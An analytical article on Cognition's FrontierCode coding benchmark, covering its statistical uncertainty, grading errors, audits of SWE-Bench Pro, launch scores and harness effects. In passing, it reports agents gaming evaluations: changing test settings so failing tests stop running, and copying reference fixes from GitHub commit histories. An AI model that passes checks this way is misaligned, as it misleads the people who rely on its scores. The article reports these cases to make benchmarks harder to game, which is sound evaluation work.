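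DeepSWE-preview's attempts at the same task also tended to have the same result. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every try, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in five tries. The real figure was much lower because the agent failed some tasks nearly every time.

### The missing error bars

On launch day, the commenter tedsanders asked in streamer45's thread why Cognition's graphs had no error bars, given that Diamond has only 50 problems. swyx replied that each problem has 20 to 40 rubric items and that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs.

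Twenty to 40 items on 50 tasks make 1,000 to 2,000 items. If they were independent, like separate coin tosses, the standard error of a 13.4% score would be about one percentage point. (A standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. A range of about two standard errors either side should contain the true value 95% of the time.)

Items within a task are far from independent. A single misunderstanding of the request may lead an agent to fail the hidden tests, write a useless test of its own and edit the wrong file. The blocker rule makes the items even more dependent, because failing one blocker cancels every mark the patch has earned. Using 30 items instead of 5 lets the grader distinguish more finely between passing patches, but it adds no information about how the agent would do on another task.

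*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the same problem on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for questions that share a passage raised it to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 independent questions would give.

More runs would not help as much as swyx suggested either. Miller splits the uncertainty of an average into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from luck on each attempt. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each:

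variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts / *K*) / *n*

Extra attempts shrink only the second part. Extra tasks shrink both.

Cognition's announcement gives no results for individual tasks, so an outsider can only estimate the uncertainty. A rough estimate for Diamond needs three assumptions:

- The tasks are an independent random sample from a larger pool of equally hard ones.
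- Every attempt scores either 0 or 1. Since passing patches really score a little less than 1, this slightly overstates the uncertainty.
- Half of the variance in single attempts comes from differences between tasks, and half from luck.

The third assumption comes from DeepSWE-preview's results. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 points, which is half the variance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

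For a score of 13.4%, the variance of a single attempt is 0.134 × 0.866, or 0.116. Half of this, 0.058, comes from differences between tasks. The other half comes from luck, and averaging five attempts reduces it to 0.0116. The two parts add up to about 0.070. Dividing by 50 tasks and taking the square root gives 0.037, a standard error of 3.7 points.

The same method gives these figures for all three of Claude Opus 4.8's launch scores:

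| Set | Score | Standard error if Cognition reran the same tasks | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | 95% range for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (50 tasks) | 13.4% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points | 6% to 21% |
| Main (100) | 34.3% | 1.5 points | 3.7 points | 27% to 42% |
| Extended (150) | 51.8% | 1.3 points | 3.2 points | 46% to 58% |

The third assumption has little effect on the result for Diamond. If all tasks were equally hard, the standard error for new tasks would be 2.2 points, and if the agent always passed or always failed a given task, it would be 4.8. The other simplifications also matter. Diamond's 50 tasks come from at most 36 repositories, so some share a codebase and a maintainer, which probably makes the true uncertainty larger. Because so few attempts passed, the range should also extend further above 13.4% than below it.

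Increasing the number of runs from five to fifty would reduce Diamond's standard error only from 3.7 to 3.4 points, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 2.6.

Cognition could calculate all of this properly from its own results without revealing any prompts. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for this, which works from a table of scores for each item and allows for repeated attempts.

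### Picking the best reasoning effort

Reporting each model's best score across effort settings is sensible, because comparing models at the same label would be arbitrary when one company's "medium" may involve several times as much reasoning as another's. But the best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

Suppose a model's true score on Diamond is 12% at all five of its effort levels. With a run-to-run standard error of 1.5 points, Cognition might measure 10.1%, 11.4%, 12.1%, 12.6% and 13.8%. The average is 12%, but the reported score would be the highest of the five, 13.8%.

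For normally distributed noise, the highest of five results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth. The expected excess grows with the number of levels:

| Effort levels tried | Average excess in the reported score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |

A model with five settings would thus have an advantage of almost a point over an equally good model with two. These figures are for the worst case, in which all the settings are equally good. If one setting is much better than the rest, it will come first almost every time, and choosing it hardly inflates the score.

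Noise seems to affect the order of the effort levels. One reader of Cognition's launch charts noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, apparently on Diamond. That 2.3-point gap could easily be chance, though more reasoning may occasionally hurt.

Another reader asked on Hacker News whether choosing each model's best effort level biased the comparison, especially between models with different numbers of levels. swyx replied that internal charts had shown no meaningful effect on the ranking, but gave no figures. Cognition could remove the bias by choosing the effort level from one set of runs and reporting the score from a new set.

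### When a difference between two models is real

Two models attempt the same tasks, so a comparison can be more precise than their separate error bars suggest. If both find the same tasks hard, an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the formula, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks:

SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

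At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 on Diamond by 13.4% to 6.3%, a gap of 7.1 points. By the same rough method, their standard errors for new tasks are 3.7 and 2.7 points. If the two models' scores are uncorrelated across tasks, the 95% margin on the gap is about 9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If the correlation is 0.5, a value Miller uses in an example, the margin is about 6.5 points, slightly less than the lead. Rerunning the same 50 tasks would typically change the gap by only about 2 points, so Claude Opus 4.8 was almost certainly better on those tasks. This result is weaker evidence that it would win on another 50.

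Small gaps are much harder to interpret. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's coding model as "within one point" of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on version 1.1's Main set, where SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. If the correlation is again 0.5, the margin of error on that gap is between 7 and 8 points. The models may be equally good on tasks of this kind, but Fable 5.1 could also be 8 points better, or SWE-2 nearly 7 points better. Even a rerun on the same 100 tasks could easily put SWE-2 ahead.

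## Quality control and the claim of 81% fewer grading errors

More tasks and more runs reduce the noise in a FrontierCode score but can't correct a faulty grader, because a rubric item that rejects good code will reject it from every model on every run. Lu and colleagues describe how Cognition looks for such faults before accepting a task, and claim that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading errors than older benchmarks.

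### How authors attack their own rubrics

A unit test either passes or fails, so a reviewer can check it against one patch at a time. A rubric also has to score the better of two working patches higher, which a reviewer can check only by comparing several patches. Cognition's process has six steps, shown here with the online shop whose basket should refuse negative prices:

1. The author goes through the rubric by hand and writes down the reason for each item. This mainly prevents false negatives. If the only reason to require that the error message name the item is that the reference solution does so, the author should drop the requirement.
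2. The author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, to expose false positives. A patch that refuses −1 and −2 but no other negative price might pass, in which case the hidden test needs more prices.
3. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for further ways to cheat. It might change the project's test settings so that failing tests no longer run.
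4. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, to expose false negatives. If it puts the price check in a separate function, a rule that allows changes only inside `add_item` would wrongly reject it.
5. The author writes four solutions meant to land at different scores between 0 and 100%. This tests whether the rubric ranks patches sensibly. If a clumsy patch scores as high as a clean one, the rubric needs another item or different weights.
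6. An experienced team leader reviews the task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher reviews it with the leader and the author. Reviewers can send it back at any stage. For a random subset of tasks, researchers also write their own solutions, which can reveal a requirement missing from the prompt.

The blocker rule limits what the fifth step can achieve. In the shop's rubric, the two blockers are worth 6 of the 10 points, so every patch scores either 0 or at least 60%. An author who wanted a mediocre patch to score 30% would have to move points from the blockers to the other items.

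Loosening tests so that they stop rejecting correct solutions can also make them accept wrong ones. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had a language model loosen the tests of 79 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had seemed fine. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. A FrontierCode author who loosens a rubric after the fourth step should therefore test the bad solutions against it again.

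Ordinary review is weaker protection. Deng and colleagues had a professional engineer review every problem in SWE-Bench Pro, remove ambiguous tests and confirm that the problem was solvable, yet OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. Deliberate attacks find faults that reviewers miss. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated plausible but wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified and used them to write stricter tests. It strengthened the tests for half the tasks, and the new tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents.

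A weakness of the fourth step is that the author already knows the reference solution and may not think of the approach a stranger would take. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) gave each repaired set of instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the repair only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Cognition researchers provide a similar check by solving tasks themselves, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many tasks the researchers tried or how often their solutions passed.

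### When the reference solution is not what the project merged

In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition had people and AI agents audit the newer tasks more strictly, and the auditors often found edge cases that the projects' solutions had missed. One agent found a security vulnerability in a project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

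Copying a merged change without checking it can make a benchmark reward a bug. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The project had added an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of", and corrected it later. SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from the faulty change. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the operator returns "false", so an agent that writes the operator correctly fails.

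Correcting such mistakes is clearly right, but it makes "what a maintainer would merge" harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues write that "any PR that satisfies these standards would actually be approved". Their definition of a blocker adds the converse, that a maintainer would refuse any patch that fails one. Merged changes are a natural test of the converse because maintainers accepted them. If a merged change fails a blocker, the maintainers either missed a fault or applied a lower standard at the time than the rubric sets now.

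Cognition does not report how many merged changes would pass. The 60% and 80% are upper limits on the share that would fail. The true share is probably well below them, since some reference solutions differ only because the task combines several pull requests. The nearest comparison is METR's study, in which maintainers accepted 68% of the changes their projects had merged. Without a similar baseline for FrontierCode, readers can't compare a model's score of 50% with what good human contributors would have scored.

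FrontierCode's standard is also stricter than everyday practice, since few pull requests get 40 hours of a maintainer's attention followed by an audit. The benchmark measures something closer to what a maintainer would merge after noticing every problem. Most users would want that standard for a security fix.

### Two meanings of 81%

Lu and colleagues use the 81% figure in two ways. Near the top of their announcement, they say FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, they say FrontierCode produces "81% less misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks", which includes false negatives and doesn't specify the benchmarks. They probably meant the first, since Cognition's Scott Wu wrote of "~80% fewer false positives" on X.

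The difference matters because a grader can avoid false positives by being strict. A grader that rejected every patch would have none. FrontierCode's many blockers make it stricter, and a low false positive rate would not show how much good code they reject.

An audit by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, provides some numbers to compare. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Suppose Cognition found the same rates, and that both are shares of all patches:

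- If the 81% refers to false positives, FrontierCode's rate is 8.5% × 0.19, or about 1.6%. Its false negative rate could be anything.
- If it refers to all errors, the total falls from 32.5% to about 6.2%. False positives alone could make up all of that, in which case their rate would have fallen by only 27%.

Datacurve measured 0.3% false positives and 1.1% false negatives for DeepSWE. Under the first meaning, FrontierCode would have more false positives than that, which would weaken Lu and colleagues' claim that its scores are "the most accurate ranking currently available". But Datacurve was rating its own benchmark, and the two companies may have judged patches differently.

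Lu and colleagues describe their method only as analyzing agent trajectories, the records of what agents did on each task. They chart both error rates by benchmark but do not say who decided whether a patch was good, how many patches they examined or which models wrote them.

Cognition also doesn't define the rate. Suppose two benchmarks each grade 100 patches. The first accepts 80, of which 10 are bad, and the second accepts 16, of which 2 are bad. Both reject only bad patches.

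| False positives as a share of | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| all patches | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 80% lower |
| accepted patches | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | none |
| bad patches | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 86 (2.3%) | 93% lower |

A pass is equally trustworthy on both benchmarks, but the second has an 80% lower error rate only because its tasks are harder. FrontierCode's Main and Diamond sets are hard enough for this effect to matter.

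The comparison would also be unfair to SWE-Bench Pro if Cognition's analysis counted working patches as false positives because no maintainer would merge them, since SWE-Bench Pro doesn't check whether maintainers would merge a patch.

### How faulty is SWE-Bench Pro?

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. It does not cover FrontierCode, or SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had given up on in February. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

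In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that an agent could have worked out. A researcher made the final decision, which gave the count of 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before they looked at the automated analysis. This gave the count of 249 (34.1%).

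The faults fell into four main groups: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little. Only the last group produces false positives, the type of error that Cognition's headline claim refers to. The two reviews also differed most on this group. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

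Both figures may be too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks with weak tests, which tend to pass solutions that should fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* started from 100 random tasks, used Claude to help analyse them, and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task required letting users register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one.

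Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged a task only if both models thought its tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 258 of the 731 tasks, or 35%. Unlike Cognition, they published how well their method works. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, it caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It caught only 78% of the known cases from SWE-Bench Pro, and they couldn't measure false alarms there because they had no known good tasks.

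Dan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, changed the most tasks, repairing 391 and removing 89, together 66% of the total. Many of the repairs only narrowed which tests the grader runs, so the 66% is not the share of tasks that were misgraded. But 141 of the tasks had tests that depended on something the instructions never stated. One test expected a Mac application to be named "Sample", although the instructions implied "Sample.app". After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Clearer instructions made some of them easier, but the result suggests that faulty tasks caused many of the earlier failures.

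Agents can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. Dan and colleagues found a leading model copying reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it passed only 237 of those tasks after they blocked the site. The copied code is correct, so whether such a pass counts as a false positive depends on the definition.

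These audits mostly count faulty tasks, whereas Cognition's 81% seems to refer to misgraded patches, so the figures can't be converted into each other. The audits still make a large improvement over SWE-Bench Pro believable, because so many of its tasks were faulty. FrontierCode's advantage is probably smaller over the repaired version, from which Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests. They also block access to GitHub while an agent works and grade its patch in a clean copy of the project.

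### What it would take to check the claim

In a proper check, the same agents would attempt tasks from both benchmarks. Without seeing the grader's verdicts, maintainers would then judge a sample of accepted and rejected patches against one written definition of a good patch. Cognition could publish the number of good and bad patches in each group without revealing any tasks.

The sample would need many tasks, not just many patches. In an audit like Datacurve's, each task contributes 30 of the 900 patches. If one task's grader wrongly accepted all 30, that would add 3.3 percentage points to the false positive rate, twice the 1.6% estimated for FrontierCode above. Even if an auditor found no fault in 30 random tasks, up to about 10% of the benchmark's tasks could still be faulty. FrontierCode has only 150 tasks, so Cognition could have all of them checked.

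An auditor could check the tests using the rule in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 training tasks. That audit counts a suspected error only after running code that demonstrates it, either a reasonable fix that the tests reject or a faulty patch that they accept. Running code can't show whether a patch follows a project's conventions, so maintainers would still need to check the items that an LLM judges.

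No outside group has published such a check. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so the listing is not independent confirmation. The tasks are private, so an auditor would need Cognition's permission to see them.

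## The first results, June 2026

When Cognition announced FrontierCode on June 8, 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three sets of tasks.

| Score in June 2026 | Diamond (hardest 50) | Main (hardest 100) | Extended (all 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 25.5% | about 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 4.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

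The lead lasted one day, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The new model scored 29.3% on Diamond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

Most of the figures in the table come from Lu and colleagues. GPT-5.5's score on Main comes from Agentpedia, which took it from the system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model. The 44.7% for Extended comes from a reader in streamer45's Hacker News thread, who took it from one of Cognition's charts. The reader did not name the set, but the figure is too high for Main or Diamond.

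Press reports give GPT-5.5's Diamond score as either 6.3% or 5.7%. The lower number comes from the system card, which Digital Applied (2026) notes compares the models at "xhigh" effort. Cognition reports each model's score at its best effort setting, so GPT-5.5 probably reached 6.3% at a different setting.

The card also gives pass rates, which on Diamond were 14.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.4% for GPT-5.5, and on Main were 37.3% and 28.2%. Dividing each score by its pass rate shows that Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches earned about 92% of the available marks on both sets, and GPT-5.5's about 90%. The two models' passing patches were therefore almost equally good, and Claude Opus 4.8 led because more of its patches passed.

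Lu and colleagues call Kimi K2.6 the best open-source model, but they tested only some of the candidates. Readers in the thread asked about DeepSeek and Xiaomi's MiMo, two cheaper Chinese model families. swyx replied that the launch had focused on frontier models, but one reader objected that the chart also included Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model.

### Scores on the easy, middle and hard tasks

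The subtraction that gave Claude Opus 4.8's and Kimi K2.6's scores on each third of the tasks also works for GPT-5.5.

| Approximate score in June 2026 | Easiest 50 | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 45% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

These figures are exact, apart from rounding, if each model did best at the same effort on every set, and too low otherwise. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 did best on Extended at an effort where it scored only 33% on Main. Subtracting its best Main score, 34.3%, gives 87% on the easiest 50, but its real score at that effort would be about 89%. The middle 50 figures can be too low for the same reason. GPT-5.5's row is the roughest because its figures come from different sources.

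Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points behind the leader on the easiest third and 27 points behind on the middle third, a gap that accounts for about 60% of its deficit on Extended. Lu and colleagues describe "a large gap between open-source models and the frontier", which is true of the middle third. On Diamond, though, Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro finished less than a point ahead of Kimi K2.6.

The scores for each third of the tasks are more useful than the headline score for choosing a model. Claude Opus 4.8's Diamond score was 3.5 times Kimi K2.6's, but a developer might hardly have noticed the difference between them on the easiest tasks.

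### GPT-5.5 used far fewer tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word, and developers usually pay by the token. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Claude Opus 4.8, and they consider GPT-5.5 the better value.

The reader who found the 44.7% figure also reported that GPT-5.5 used 21,000 tokens at xhigh effort, while Claude Opus 4.8 used 75,000 at "max", its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.9%, about 5 points higher, with 3.6 times as many tokens. The reader argued that Claude Opus 4.8 "just loops harder", and bet that GPT-5.5 would overtake it if given four times as many tokens.

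A simple way to use them would be to let GPT-5.5 try each task four times. With a 6.4% chance of passing a Diamond task on each attempt, it would pass at least once in four tries 23% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.936⁴), well above Claude Opus 4.8's 14.5%. The real figure would be lower, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Someone would also have to pick the good patch from the four, which the agent can't do reliably without knowing the maintainer's criteria.

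Reviewing patches also takes time. At these pass rates, a maintainer would reject about 15 of GPT-5.5's Diamond patches for every one worth merging, and about 6 of Claude Opus 4.8's. If the ratio of 3.6 also held on Diamond, GPT-5.5 would still produce about 1.6 times as many passing patches per token. GPT-5.5 was probably cheaper where a failed attempt matters little, such as on easy tasks with good automated tests. Claude Opus 4.8 could easily have been cheaper overall where an expert has to read every patch.

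Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because companies split text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. One commenter in the thread complained that Anthropic's way of splitting text had changed with Claude Opus 4.7, so even two Claude models' token counts may not be comparable. Cognition's charts let readers compare scores by dollars and number of steps as well as by tokens.

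Another commenter objected that if a leaderboard ignores cost, an absurdly expensive model can come first and still be useless. swyx agreed that cost matters but pointed out that the announcement's second chart already plotted scores against it. The commenter apologised and said more benchmarks should lead with such a chart.

### Older models on the easiest tasks

Cognition also ran older models on FrontierCode, and swyx described the results in a post on X. On the easiest third of the tasks, the pass rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 41% to 74% within four months in late 2025. The dates fit Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in August and November of that year.

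At a 41% pass rate, an agent produces about 1.4 unacceptable patches for every acceptable one. At 74%, it produces about 0.35, a quarter as many. Latent Space's *FrontierCode Benchmarking* (2026) credits this acceleration with letting developers hand over whole goals instead of supervising each step. Latent Space is swyx's own newsletter, and the benchmark doesn't measure why developers changed their habits, but a fourfold drop in unacceptable patches per acceptable one would be a good reason.

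The 33-point rise is too large to be noise, even with only 50 tasks. Progress continued after November, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the same third in June 2026. The Opus models therefore more than doubled their pass rate there in less than a year.

The choice of tasks may exaggerate the total rise. If Cognition ranked the tasks by how well recent models did on them, the easiest third consists of tasks that recent models can do, and older models would look worse by comparison than on tasks chosen in advance. This selection would not explain why so much of the rise happened in four months. Newer models may also have seen more of the projects' public code in training.

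Newer models scored higher than older ones on FrontierCode's easiest tasks, which bears on the claim by Entropic Thoughts that merge rates had stopped rising. METR's data ended in the middle of the four months that swyx described. However, an automatic grader judged FrontierCode's patches, whereas maintainers had judged METR's.

### Was Claude Opus 4.8 really so far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7?

According to Latent Space, the developer theo asked about the variance and reproducibility of the scores, and Cognition replied. One result invited suspicion because Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 2.5 times as high as its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. On Diamond, that ratio would put Opus 4.7 at about 5.4%.

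A ratio makes the improvement look larger than it was. The difference is 8 percentage points, or the equivalent of four tasks out of 50. The blocker rule also turns small gains in reliability into large gains in the pass rate. Suppose a task has ten blockers and an agent has the same independent chance of clearing each one:

- With a 75% chance per blocker, it passes 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of the time.
- With an 82% chance, it passes 0.82¹⁰ = 13.7% of the time.

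A 7-point improvement on each blocker therefore multiplies the pass rate by almost 2.5, though the effect is weaker if failures occur together.

Extra reasoning may explain part of the gain. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model performs better on coding tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 and uses about as many tokens when both run at their default effort settings. But Anthropic recommends a higher setting for difficult tasks, and the 13.4% on Diamond came from xhigh effort. Comparing both models' scores at the same number of tokens would show how much of the gain came from the model itself.

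A third possible cause is the selection of Diamond's tasks. If Cognition chose them partly because Claude Opus 4.7 had failed them, that model's score would be too low.

Outsiders can't rerun the private tasks to settle the matter. When a reader in the thread asked whether Cognition planned to release them, swyx answered "yep", which contradicts the announcement. swyx also hoped that an outside evaluation company would run FrontierCode on its own systems.

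### When more effort gave lower scores

Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped between low and medium effort, and *What FrontierCode Actually Tells*, by Critical Insights, points out that it also dipped slightly between xhigh and max on the Diamond chart. In both cases, the model did better with less reasoning.

The same thing seems to have happened on the full set. Claude Opus 4.8's best score on Extended was 51.8%, but the reader's 49.9% was for max effort, so a lower setting must have scored about 2 points higher. That setting probably also used fewer than 75,000 tokens, in which case the comparison with GPT-5.5 at max effort overstates how many tokens Claude Opus 4.8 needed for its best result.

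Each of these reversals is small enough to be noise. A real decline is also plausible, because an agent with more time may make more changes. On most benchmarks an unnecessary change doesn't lower the score as long as the tests pass, but on FrontierCode it can exceed a limit on the patch's scope and reduce the score to zero. Cognition could test this explanation by publishing how often patches at each effort level failed the scope checks.

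GPT-5.5's scores on Diamond hardly changed with reasoning effort. Critical Insights puts them at about 5 to 6% at every setting and concludes that something other than the amount of reasoning was holding the model back. That may be right, since more thinking won't help an agent that has misunderstood what the maintainer wants and never checks its assumption. But Diamond contains only the hardest tasks, and the scores are so close to zero that a modest benefit from extra effort would be hard to see.

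### Which harness did each model use?

The announcement does not name the harnesses the models ran in. A commenter in streamer45's thread asked about this, because a model's performance can depend on the tools it has. For example, some harnesses have the model quote a passage and supply its replacement, while others have it write a patch. AI companies train their models in their own harnesses, so a model may make more mistakes with an unfamiliar editing tool.

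swyx answered that the published scores came from "house" harnesses, such as Codex for GPT models and Claude Code for Opus. That leaves some of the other models unexplained. Another commenter asked which harness Cognition had used for MiniMax, a Chinese company that had not released one, and got no answer in the thread.

When each model runs in its maker's own harness, the leaderboard compares combinations of model and harness. This is useful to a developer choosing between Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, since those are the products on sale. It is less useful to someone who wants to know which model is better, or who plans to use both models in a third harness such as Devin.

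Some invented Diamond scores show how much the choice could matter:

| | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% |

In this example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 4 points higher than GPT-5.5 in either harness. But a leaderboard that runs each model in its own maker's harness would show a 7-point lead, 13% to 6%. The extra 3 points come from Claude Code, which is the better harness for both models.

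The evidence suggests that models gain at most a modest advantage from running in their own company's harness. swyx said the team had seen examples of each model doing better in another company's harness, and thought people overestimated the advantage. swyx gave no figures and did not answer a follow-up question about which outside harnesses had worked best.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports swyx's view. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared their time horizons with those from METR's own general-purpose harnesses. Neither company's harness did better. The 10-point swing that Brand and Denain reported was for GPT-4o, a much older model, so newer models may depend less on their tools.

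METR's result may not fully apply to FrontierCode, because time horizons depend on whether an agent completes a task, while FrontierCode also grades how the agent wrote the code. A harness usually comes with standing instructions to the model. If one harness's instructions include keeping changes small and running the project's linter, and another's do not, the first could score higher on the items that FrontierCode adds to ordinary tests.

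The harness also affects token counts because it controls how much of each file and command output goes to the model. GPT-5.5's efficiency may therefore be partly due to Codex.

Comparisons between models from the same company are safer, as long as Cognition used the same version of the harness for both. Running every model in one neutral harness, as well as in its own, would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Epoch AI at least records the harness for each model in its data on version 1.1.

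### How the scores compared with users' experience

The commenters disagreed about which model was better in practice. One called Claude Opus 4.8 lazy and much worse than GPT-5.5 on their own tasks. Another considered both strong and ranked every other model a tier or two below them. Such reports depend on the kind of work and the harness, so they neither confirm nor refute the leaderboard.

One commenter took the poor score of SWE-1.6, Cognition's own model, as a sign of honesty. The score does make it less likely that Cognition designed the benchmark to favor its own model, but it is not evidence that the grading is accurate.

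A more substantial criticism came from a developer who works through each change with the model, from planning to review. The developer said Claude Opus 4.8 was worse at this than Claude Opus 4.7, even though its FrontierCode score was much higher. FrontierCode does not test this kind of collaboration, because the agent receives one prompt and works alone until it submits a patch. Training a model to do well under those conditions might make it less likely to ask questions or wait for comments.

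Another commenter proposed adding a simulated reviewer, a language model that knows some of the maintainer's criteria and answers the agent's questions. The benchmark could then measure how much help each agent needs to reach a mergeable patch. The commenter noted that Kimi and Claude Sonnet had similar scores and asked whether one was far from a solution while the other needed only a couple of corrections, both of which FrontierCode scores as zero.

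swyx replied that interaction would be harder to measure and automate, and that Cognition's priority was agents that work without supervision. That is a reasonable goal for the company behind Devin, but it makes the scores less informative for developers who expect to review a first draft and ask for changes.

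## Versions 1.1 and 2.0, and how the scores moved

Cognition has revised FrontierCode twice. Version 1.1 came within a month of the launch and changed how the benchmark treats agents that look up the answer online. Version 2.0 followed on October 27, 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the Main set rose 12 points with version 1.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1's Main set.

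### Looking up the answer online

Version 1.1 allows agents to read documentation online, as a human programmer would, but not to consult the project's own fix, which they may find because the repositories are public. Epoch AI reports that Cognition gives a run a score of zero if it flags the agent for consulting a source that contains the solution.

In the jsonschema task, for example, an agent could read a manual page about C++ output streams, but it would score zero if it copied `LOG_WARNING()` from a later version of jsonschema on GitHub, even if the patch met every item in the rubric.

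Other coding benchmarks have had the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination and gives the example of agents on SWE-bench Verified that learned about later changes to a repository from its commit history. Developers fixing a new bug have no existing fix to copy. Terminal-Bench also gives a score of zero to runs that find solutions on the internet, and it now requires a record of the agent's steps for every passing run on its version 2.0 leaderboard.

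Blocking the internet would be simpler, and Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. But a block cuts agents off from material a human contributor would use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, argues that broad access can be a fair part of a test and is a problem only when it changes what the score means.

Cognition's rule keeps the working conditions realistic, but it requires telling fair searches from unfair ones, and Epoch AI does not describe how the flagging works. Missing an unfair search inflates the score, while flagging a fair one gives a good patch a zero. Some searches are hard to classify, such as one that turns up a forum post containing half of the fix.

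Version 1.1 has results only for Main and Extended, so it has no counterpart to Claude Opus 4.8's 13.4% on Diamond, the number that most launch coverage repeated. Readers can still use the two scores to work out how a model did on the easiest 50 tasks, but they can no longer separate its results on the hardest 50 from those on the middle 50.

### Why did Claude Opus 4.8 gain 12 points?

On June 30, Cognition warned on X that rankings "may change slightly with coming adjustments to FrontierCode". Eight days later Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, announced a new Cognition model and compared it with others on version 1.1. Two of those models also have scores on the original Main set:

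| Main (100 tasks) | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 43.0% | +17.5 |

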